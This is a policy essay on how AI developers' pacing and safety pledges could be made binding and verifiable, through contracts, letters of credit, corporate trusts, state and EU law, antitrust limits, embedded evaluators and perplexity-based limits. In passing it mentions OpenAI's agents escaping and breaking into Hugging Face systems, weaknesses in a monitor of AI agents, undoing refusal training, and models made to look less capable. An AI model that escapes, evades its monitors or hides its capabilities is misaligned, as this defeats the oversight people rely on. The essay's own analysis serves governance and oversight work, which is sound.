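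A penalty is harder to waive if it takes effect by default, like Congress's spending cuts of 2011. Patell and Guest point to the United Nations' 2015 arrangement for Iran's nuclear program. Any participant in the deal could report a serious breach, and sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Each permanent member of the Council could veto that vote, so any one of them could restore the sanctions alone. Britain, France and Germany brought them back in 2025. A developer could copy this by giving several trustees with different interests the power to block the return of its deposit, but it would have to trust them not to block it unfairly.

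### Giving up the ability to race

A *foreclosure guarantee* removes the option of breaking a promise. A state might build AI systems that can't design new weapons, or that always refuse to. Patell and Guest think current methods can't do this. Users often get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo its refusal training. Rivals would also have to be sure there was no secret system without the restriction, and that the restricted system wouldn't help build an unrestricted successor. A ban on everything that might contribute to a weapon would rule out much useful science.

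A developer that promised never to build a certain capability would face all these problems. It could more easily give up the means of racing for a limited time, for example with chips that lock after a set amount of training. Patell and Guest similarly argue that a missile that only has to check its location is harder to fool than one that has to detect whether its country is under attack. Counting calculations is likewise easier for a chip than determining whether a model is dangerous. But a company can buy more chips, so locking the ones it already owns would also require a way to detect new ones.

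A company's government may also prevent it from keeping its word. Patell and Guest expect the American government may buy strategic capabilities from AI companies or become more closely involved with them. Foreign observers may assume this has already happened. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power. Even if a foreign rival believes that a developer would forfeit its deposit by racing, the rival may therefore expect the American government to order the developer to race and cover the loss.

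## Who can enforce an AI company's commitment, and who can waive it?

A developer may face no consequences for breaking a promise if nobody has the right to complain. How firmly a commitment device binds a developer depends on who can take a breach to a judge or regulator, how large the penalty is, how quickly it arrives, and who can release the developer from the commitment.

A published safety policy is a weak commitment. In American law, a promise to the public with nothing given in return isn't normally a contract, so a reader of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* couldn't sue to enforce it. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises to investigate and to update its board every quarter. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. The only penalty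 for a breach is how customers, recruits and journalists react, and the board can release the company from its commitments by approving a new version of the policy.

### Contracts, bonds and deposits

A developer can turn a policy into a contract by promising it to someone who gives something in return, such as a customer or a cloud provider, who can then sue if the developer breaks the promise. But courts usually award only the suing party's losses from the breach, and a hospital that buys a chatbot can't show that it lost money because the developer trained its next model too early. The contract therefore has to specify in advance how much the developer owes for a breach.

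American courts won't enforce a contract's penalty for breach if it is far larger than the likely or actual harm. This limits commitment devices, because the penalty has to exceed what the developer would gain by breaking its promise, even if the other party would lose little. English courts are more lenient. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge on a driver who had overstayed in a free car park. The overstay had cost the operator nothing, but the court held that the operator had a legitimate interest in deterring it. An AI safety charity might claim a similar interest in a developer's restraint, though that would extend the ruling far beyond parking.

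Even a valid claim can take years to resolve. Builders often provide a performance bond, under which an insurer pays the client if the builder doesn't finish, but the insurer may first dispute that the builder failed. With an escrow account, the agent may respond to a dispute by handing the money to a court and waiting for a ruling. A standby letter of credit is faster, because the bank promises to pay when it receives a specified document and normally can't refuse just because someone disputes the facts behind it. A developer could arrange for its bank to pay $1 billion on receiving an embedded evaluator's certificate that training had begun before an agreed date.

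The developer in the tripwire example stood to gain $1 billion by skipping a ten-week halt, so a letter of credit for slightly more would deter it. Anthropic could back a letter of that size with less than 1% of its $131 billion in cash. The bank can't cancel the letter without the holder's consent, but the holder might sell that consent for less than the letter's full amount. A rival holding the letter would be less willing to sell, but a contract in which rivals restrain each other may break antitrust law.

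### What can Anthropic's trustees do?

A developer can also build restraint into its own legal structure. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This status protects directors from investors' lawsuits if they give up profit for safety, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) explains, but it doesn't require them to do so.

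Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike this balance. In a listed company, they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's price on 30 November, $2 million bought about 20,000 shares. Someone harmed by a model has no such right. When shareholders do sue, judges will accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no personal stake in it.

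Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a single special share, which new shares can't dilute. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the special share lapses if the group holding it has fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, outside investors can't force the company to keep or drop a pledge. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and would gain about $2.6 billion on paper if dropping a pledge raised the share price by 11%. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which would still leave each with about $500 million of that gain.

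The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to give some power over Anthropic to trustees who have no financial interest in the company. They elect and can remove four of its seven directors. The Trust's formal powers are narrower than those described in *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), which says it can stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies the Trust any authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees have a right to advance notice of certain important board actions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The board must consult them when it changes the safety policy, but it doesn't need their consent.

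The trustees have one veto that bears directly on racing. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a dangerous model mainly because its rivals already create much of the same danger, its policy requires both the board and the Trust to approve the risk report. The trustees can also demand an outside review and reject the proposed reviewers. But these powers come from the policy, so the board could revoke them after consulting the Trust.

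The trustees' remaining option would be to replace directors, but that may not give them a majority of the board. In October 2026 one of their four seats was empty, so their appointees held three of the six filled seats. Before the share offering, the chief executive could break a tied vote, as loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Filling the empty seat would give the Trust's appointees a majority. But for one designated seat among the four, a board committee can reject the Trust's choice of director, or its removal of one without cause, and put the decision to an employee vote. If the employees side with the committee, the trustees can be sure of only three of the seven seats. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

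Shareholders may also be able to change or abolish the Trust, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the share offering. loops found no such power in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which isn't public. A rival therefore can't tell how many votes it would take to remove the trustees.

The power to dismiss people can also fail when used. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and four days later he was back. Most of the directors who had removed him were leaving, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty if they replaced directors to enforce a long halt, since many employees own shares and could leave for a rival.

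### OpenAI's promises to two states

OpenAI began as a charity, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California can go to court to protect a charity's assets and purpose. When OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation under the charity's control in October 2025, both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the plan in return for commitments from OpenAI.

On safety and security questions, the directors of OpenAI's business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of OpenAI's charity can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company must also tell the attorneys general in advance about important changes to its governance.

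These undertakings are harder to waive than a policy, because OpenAI can't rewrite them alone. It can lobby an attorney general, but it can't lawfully pay one to waive them, as it might pay a charity holding a letter of credit. But the undertakings only allow the committee to halt a model's release; they don't require it to do so under stated conditions. If the committee approved a dangerous model after considering it properly, an attorney general would have trouble proving a breach. A successful case would probably end in a court order, perhaps long after the model's release.

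### State laws that enforce the current promise

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The law covers developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Only the state's attorney general can sue to enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

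The law requires a developer to describe its thresholds and safeguards, but the developer chooses them and can change them. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change. Suppose a company's framework forbids releasing a model that fails a certain test, and a model fails. Releasing it anyway would break the law, but the company could delete the rule first, release the model, and explain the change within 30 days. Anthropic's own policy is slightly stricter about timing, because it requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

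SB 53 may not cover the pledges that matter most in a race. Anthropic says it addresses the law's requirements in separate compliance frameworks, so a promise about competitors that appears only in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* isn't part of the framework California can make the company follow. The state can still punish a materially false statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

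New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general will be able to seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer's own policy allowed the release. It would also have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul's agreement with the legislature dropped the ban and cut the fines.

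### Europe can turn an offer into an order

The European Union's AI Act goes further because it puts part of the duty in law. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which include large-scale harm to public safety. A developer can't escape that duty by editing its policy. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of their worldwide sales in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is more. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

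A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. Signatories write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and promise not to proceed if a model exceeds it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed its safety chapter. The companies set their own limits and can revise them, but they must share the changes with the Commission's AI Office, which can ask whether the new limits satisfy the Act.

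The Act also contains something close to a commitment device. If the Commission suspects that a model poses a systemic risk, the developer can offer to take certain measures, and the Commission can make that offer legally binding. The developer then needs the Commission's agreement to be released from it. But the procedure begins with a suspected risk, so a developer can't use it just to reassure its rivals with a binding promise to hold back. The Act also applies mainly to models on the European market. A developer might stay outside it by using a new model only in its American offices to speed up its research, even though its rivals fear that use.

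### When a broken promise is a deception

Laws against deceiving consumers and investors apply to safety pledges as they do to other claims. They punish a company for saying one thing while doing another. A company that openly abandons a pledge has usually deceived nobody, unless it never meant to keep the pledge.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek large penalties if the company violates it. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had misled users about privacy, and accepted a 20-year order. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order, about 9% of its sales in the previous year. Its shares rose on the day newspapers reported the amount. The case shows that a broken public promise can lead to a rule that the company can't rewrite,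 but the penalty came seven years after the order.

State penalties can be large because courts may count each misleading message separately. California courts ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $302 million, at $1,250 per message, over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. A developer that advertised a safety practice it had secretly dropped could therefore owe far more under ordinary consumer law than under SB 53.

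Investors can also sue over false statements. Since its share offering, Anthropic has been liable for material errors in its prospectus, even honest ones. But investors generally recover money only if the share price falls when the truth comes out. If Anthropic secretly broke a pledge to hold back and investors were pleased to learn that it had been racing, they would have no loss to claim. Courts also tend to treat general statements of principle as aspirations. Hewlett-Packard had praised its ethics code while its chief executive was violating it, and in 2017 a federal appeals court rejected investors' claims, partly for this reason. A specific statement such as "we wait 14 days before using a new model in research" would be easier to enforce than "we take safety seriously", because investors could prove it false.

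### Are the fines larger than the cost of holding?

A fine can deter a developer from ending a hold early only if it exceeds what the developer would gain by doing so. Anthropic's sales were running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October. If holding back a new model cost it 5% of those sales, it would lose about $78 million a week.

California's maximum fine for one violation would then equal what the company would forgo in about two hours of a halt, and New York's maximum for a repeated violation would equal what it would forgo in about six and a half. Even if a court treated every day as a separate violation, California could fine the company $7 million a week, less than a tenth of what it would earn in that time by breaking its promise. The states can punish a company for failing to publish a document, but their fines are far smaller than the cost of a halt.

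The European fine could be large enough to enforce a short hold. On sales of $81 billion, a 3% fine is $2.4 billion, about the cost of holding for 31 weeks in this example. But the Commission bases the fine on the previous year's sales, which favours a fast-growing company. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2025 were $1.4 billion, or $5.6 billion at a yearly rate. Three per cent of that is about $170 million, the cost of just over two weeks of holding. If the company thinks it has a one-in-four chance of paying the $2.4 billion, the expected fine is less than the cost of eight weeks of holding.

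None of these sums is as large as the cost of losing the race. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, so a hold that reduced its value by 1% would cost shareholders $17.5 billion, about seven times the largest European fine in the example. A letter of credit could be that large if the developer were willing to sign one.

| Device | Who can act on a breach | Penalty | Speed | Who can release the developer |
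|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | No outsider | Damage to reputation | Days, once people find out | Its own board |
| Contract with an outsider | The other party | Proven loss, or a named sum that a court accepts | Often years | The other party |
| Letter of credit | The holder | Whatever sum the developer puts up | Days | The holder |
| Public benefit status | Shareholders with enough stock | Usually a court order | Months or years | Its directors, who have wide discretion |
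| Anthropic's Trust | The trustees | Removal of directors | Perhaps weeks | The board, after consulting the Trust |
| OpenAI's undertakings | Two attorneys general | Probably a court order | Months or years | The attorneys general |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Months or years | The developer, by changing its framework |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | New York's attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Months or years | The developer, by changing its framework |
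| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide sales, or removal from the market | Months or years | The Commission; the developer can revise only its own framework |
| Deception law | The FTC, states, customers or investors | Refunds, damages, or large fines after an order | Often years | The developer, by announcing the change |

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Developers that want more than this could sign a contract with one another, but the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get less for their money, much as they would if the companies agreed to raise prices. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. They settled the case by promising not to make such agreements.

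A concern for safety isn't a complete defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because the law doesn't allow competitors to argue that competition itself is harmful. Developers who said that racing makes AI dangerous would be making a very similar argument. A common testing standard would be easier to defend, because it can help customers compare products and leaves the companies free to compete.

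On 18 September 2026, six days after the heads of four leading developers endorsed a slower pace, four subscribers sued the companies in federal court in California. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They argue that the executives agreed to slow down and that this will make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

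The subscribers have to show that there was an agreement. Companies can lawfully do the same thing if each decides independently, and endorsing a rival's essay isn't necessarily a promise to do anything. A conditional pledge is riskier, because "I will hold if you hold" sounds like an offer, and a rival that replies "so will we" comes close to accepting it. The FTC has objected even to offers that nobody accepted. In 2006 Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, settled FTC charges that it had used a public call with stock analysts to invite its only major rival to end a price war.

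Antitrust law therefore allows one developer to bind itself, which a rival can exploit, but threatens the mutual contract that would protect both. The penalty for slowing down together can also be much larger than the penalty for breaking a safety commitment. Suppose 20 million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and a court finds that an illegal joint slowdown made the service worth 5% less. The subscribers would have lost $240 million, and because antitrust law triples damages, the developers would owe $720 million. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for a single violation of its safety framework.

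### A waiver, or guidance?

Amodei had anticipated this problem in the essay that set off the September endorsements. He asked the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them, with a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting to give the public more confidence. The two positions are partly compatible. Each company can improve its own tests or admit evaluators without a waiver, but a joint schedule for holding back models would carry much more legal risk.

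Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption. According to Huamani, he argued that they could collude and stifle competition. The worry is reasonable, because four companies legally allowed to discuss when to release models could also use those discussions to keep out smaller rivals or avoid a price war.

Guidance from regulators could make talks between companies less legally risky without giving them a general licence to coordinate. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. The Justice Department will also review a proposed arrangement on request and say whether it intends to sue. But such guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs like the subscribers who sued in September. It may be enough for developers to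 share test results, but a contract to hold back needs stronger protection.

The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under a voluntary agreement sponsored by the government. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Officials have to approve the agreement and supervise the meetings, which makes collusion harder. They must also find a threat to national defence, and President Trump, who dismissed the September appeals for regulation, might not support such a finding for AI.

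### Turning pledges into law

A law that required every developer to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem and make the slowdowns start at the same time. In November 2026, Amodei proposed five elements for such a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of frontier development. A White House accord has already encouraged developers to admit embedded evaluators.

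The speed limit would be the easiest of these to enforce if it took the form of a hold, because a regulator would mainly have to check a date. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has voluntarily adopted. Investors didn't seem alarmed by the company's plans, since its shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the wait and a delay in training, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it fits the view that short delays cost companies little. It is little guide to how investors would react to a long one.

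Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with every regulation. This would give many people the right to sue, so a developer couldn't escape liability by persuading a single official. But they could sue only after the harm, and a disaster might cost far more than the company could pay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability should stay and that it isn't enough by itself.

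AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* contains more detailed rules. One would require developers to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they would publish, with limited exceptions. That would leave 5% for making models more capable. The paper assumes that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% would. If a racing developer would otherwise put half its computing power into research, as in Gan's model, the rule would cut the effective share for capabilities from 50% to about 10%.

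This rule also gives a developer less reason to cheat than a rule that leaves its machines idle, because a developer that must serve customers keeps earning money from its existing models. Auditors would need deep access to check how the company used its computing power, and they would have to stop it from evading the rule by paying another company to produce training data.

A second proposal would let developers use a model for AI research only if its training had ended at least nine months earlier. That is far stricter than Amodei's 60 to 90 days. A model's age is a fairly clear trigger, though auditors would still have to decide which uses count as AI research. The AI Futures Project expects the rule to slow progress most when AI is speeding up research most, which is when extra time would be most useful.

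In the long run, the group would prefer a ceiling on risk, enforced by independent assessors. Its example is a 1% chance per month that a company causes an irreversible catastrophe. If three companies each ran that risk independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a year would be about 30%. The group acknowledges that its figure is enormously high and offers it as an illustration of what America might achieve alone while staying ahead of China. A risk ceiling targets the danger itself, but assessors can't measure that danger as they can measure computing power. Companies would press for low estimates, and a government could demand high ones for a company it disliked.

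Any of these laws would still need an effective penalty. A developer could treat a fixed fine of a few million dollars as a small fee for racing. A fine based on the value of the extra progress gained by racing would work better, though that value is hard to estimate. A court order to stop training would be stronger still, because a company that defied it would face growing fines for contempt, and its executives could go to jail.

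A modest change to SB 53 would make pledges harder to waive. The state could require developers to give 180 days' notice before weakening their frameworks, unless a regulator agreed that the change was urgent. A company whose model failed a test then couldn't delete the test and release the model right away. Developers might respond by promising less, so the notice rule would work best alongside a legal minimum standard.

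Congress may take up AI rules after Democrats gain control of both houses in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House to be unenthusiastic about a bill. It would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Once passed, it would be equally hard to repeal, but an administration that disliked it could decline to enforce it. This is a good reason to let states go further than federal law in most areas, as Amodei insists they should be free to do. If Congress instead replaced state rules with a federal one, a developer might escape the rule if just one administration chose not to enforce it.

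## How can rivals tell whether a commitment is being kept?

Breaches have to be detectable for a regulator to fine them, and rivals can't respond to restraint they don't see. If a developer privately decides to hold back for six months, its rivals have the same information as if it had decided to race, so the decision doesn't change what they do, though it may make the developer's own work safer.

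### When the rival sees almost everything

In 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell showed that even slightly unreliable information can destroy the advantage of committing first. Suppose A has the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma table, so it always gains by racing, and B has those in the stag hunt table, so it wants to do whatever A does.

| | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
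| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A and B move at the same time, both race and each gets a payoff of 2. If A moves first and B sees the move, B copies it. A then gets 3 by holding and 2 by racing, so A holds.

Now suppose B only gets a report of A's move, and the report is wrong 5% of the time. If B is certain that A will hold, B will treat a report of racing as an error and hold anyway. But then A can race and get 4, so there is no equilibrium in which A is certain to hold. If neither developer randomizes, the only equilibrium is for both to race, even if the report is wrong only one time in a million.

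Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that mixed equilibria restore most of what A lost. In this example, A holds about 97% of the time. B always holds after a good report and races 56% of the time after a bad one. Because A sometimes races, B has a reason to take bad reports seriously. A's average payoff is 2.94, close to the 3 it would get if B saw everything. In a worse mixed equilibrium, A holds only about 10% of the time and gets 2.06, so the theory allows the good result but doesn't guarantee it. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller tested a similar game in the laboratory in 2000, and experienced players did not behave as Bagwell had predicted.

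Frequent errors do more damage than rare ones. If the report is wrong 20% of the time, A gets about 2.67 in the better equilibrium. If it is wrong more than 25% of the time, A always races, because holding isn't worthwhile even when the rival follows every report.

A penalty that B can see avoids Bagwell's problem by removing A's temptation to race. B doesn't have to look for breaches itself, because someone else can. In this example A gains 1 by racing, so if investigators would catch a quarter of breaches, the penalty must be more than 4.

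### What outsiders can see now

| What a rival would want to know | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|
| Whether a developer is training a new model | Mostly not, unless the developer discloses it |
| How it uses models internally | Only if it lets them in |
| How capable its models are | Roughly, for released models; for others, they depend on the company's figures and invited evaluators |
| Whether it has overridden a tripwire | Sometimes, if the override leads to a public release; rarely, if it happens inside the company |

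OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 shows how little an outsider can learn about training. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026), OpenAI temporarily closed some of its training systems on 20 July. For about two weeks, it also paused *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the newest model it planned to deploy. In August it restricted its Astra model to a more secure environment, and the computing power used for models of that class fell by a further 59.2% over the following week. But other models took up about 85% of what Astra lost, so someone watching OpenAI's total use of computing power would have seen a much smaller change. OpenAI published these details on 6 September, nearly seven weeks after the first closure.

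A company's internal use of AI is just as hard to follow. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found weaknesses in the system as of 21 July or earlier. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A short inspection also can't show what a company does afterwards.

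Outsiders can test the capabilities of any model they can use, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these tests are becoming less informative, based on METR's work on public models. Access to internal data doesn't remove the uncertainty. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined set of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

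Rivals can see an override if it puts a product on sale. But if Anthropic ended its 14-day wait on the tenth day, the only sign would be a researcher starting to use a new model. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed that developers should have to make a model public before using it in AI research. Outsiders could then test every model that was helping to build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, fears that this would create perverse incentives. For example, a developer in a hurry might release a model before its safeguards were ready.

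### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Amodei's September essay proposed embedded evaluators as the way to verify any pacing commitment. They would check whether a developer keeps its commitments and follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this and asked governments to require it of rivals. He cited banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees.

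Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic was also in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's escaped agents had broken into.

The METR team had six members. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that they have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees.

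METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic gave up the right to block them. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can then describe the kind of material it removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older arrangement that let Anthropic stop publication altogether, though the company removed nothing from the review.

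METR's assessment of the speed of Anthropic's research, published in November, shows what deep access can achieve. The work began in August, before the October announcement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR reported its main conclusions but could not publish most of the evidence behind them, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check, halfway through the work, of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. A rival would particularly want that figure, because a promise to slow capabilities research is largely a promise about how computing power is used.

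In May, the outside reviewer METR nonetheless wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Among other problems, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of newer evidence. A rival reading only the company's report could not have found the counting error.

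Bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agency can order the bank to change its behaviour. METR has neither power. It is at Anthropic by invitation, and it acknowledges that criticizing a company's redactions could affect its future access. But even legal powers don't guarantee that problems get fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly.

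Bank examiners report to a regulator and keep most of their findings confidential, so rival banks don't learn them. That works in banking because the regulator is the one that needs to act. In a race between AI developers, a rival may be deciding whether to keep its own commitment, so it needs to know at least whether the evaluators found a breach.

IT之家 reports that by 19 October OpenAI had not announced a plan to match Anthropic's arrangement, although Altman had welcomed the idea. OpenAI has given outsiders deep access for particular tasks, including METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which evaluators used company laptops and read thousands of logs. The companies that signed the White House accord also promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But OpenAI's late-November proposals for limiting AI development name no outside verifier, according to The Rupture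 Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

Commitments are hard to verify partly because of what companies promise. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verification is premature because developers' claims about safety are too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra would rather have evaluators investigate the risks and publish as much of the evidence as they can, so that readers can judge the conclusions themselves. Publishing this evidence would also help rivals, since companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents. Sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult.

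This objection is strong against a claim such as "our models are safe", but much weaker against a promise such as "we will not use this model in research before 1 March". An evaluator can check that promise without settling any scientific question. Companies that want rivals to trust them therefore have a reason to make narrow promises, even if those promises cover only part of the danger.

### One number for every developer

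Two developers can share a capability limit only if they can measure capability the same way. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a passage. Its *loss* is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale. Developers measure it after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text.

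OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. According to The Rupture Brief, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

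He proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning. Each developer would have to stop before its own model crossed a limit, whether or not its rivals were close to it.

They might reach that threshold quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, which show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden acceleration may come from how OpenAI measured the loss, and OpenAI admits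 its test contains little data (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

Different companies' scores aren't yet comparable. Each company tests its models on its own private code, and some code is easier to predict. They also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a 25% probability to the correct next word. If the first treats the word as one token, its loss is 1.39, while if the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 50%, its average loss per token is 0.69, although it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to a fixed limit than they are.

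Developers could fix the token problem by measuring loss per character. They would also need a shared test text that none of them had trained on. An independent body could keep the text secret and test everyone's models on it.

### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve and a response to OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wants to work on shared measures but argues that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

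Pretraining loss misses much of what makes a model capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that they scored 127 and 149 on a combined index of capability. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

Developers could also cheat by making their models look less capable than they are. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly whenever a Z came up, so its loss would understate its abilities. Developers usually want their models to look strong on benchmarks, but a limit gives them a reason to make their models look weak. Kaplan thinks a developer could also manipulate a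 broad index of capabilities, but that doing so would be harder.

The remaining drawback is that developers who could no longer improve pretraining under the limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan says "may be a more dangerous path". Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing but worse than other pacing proposals, and could be part of a larger scheme.

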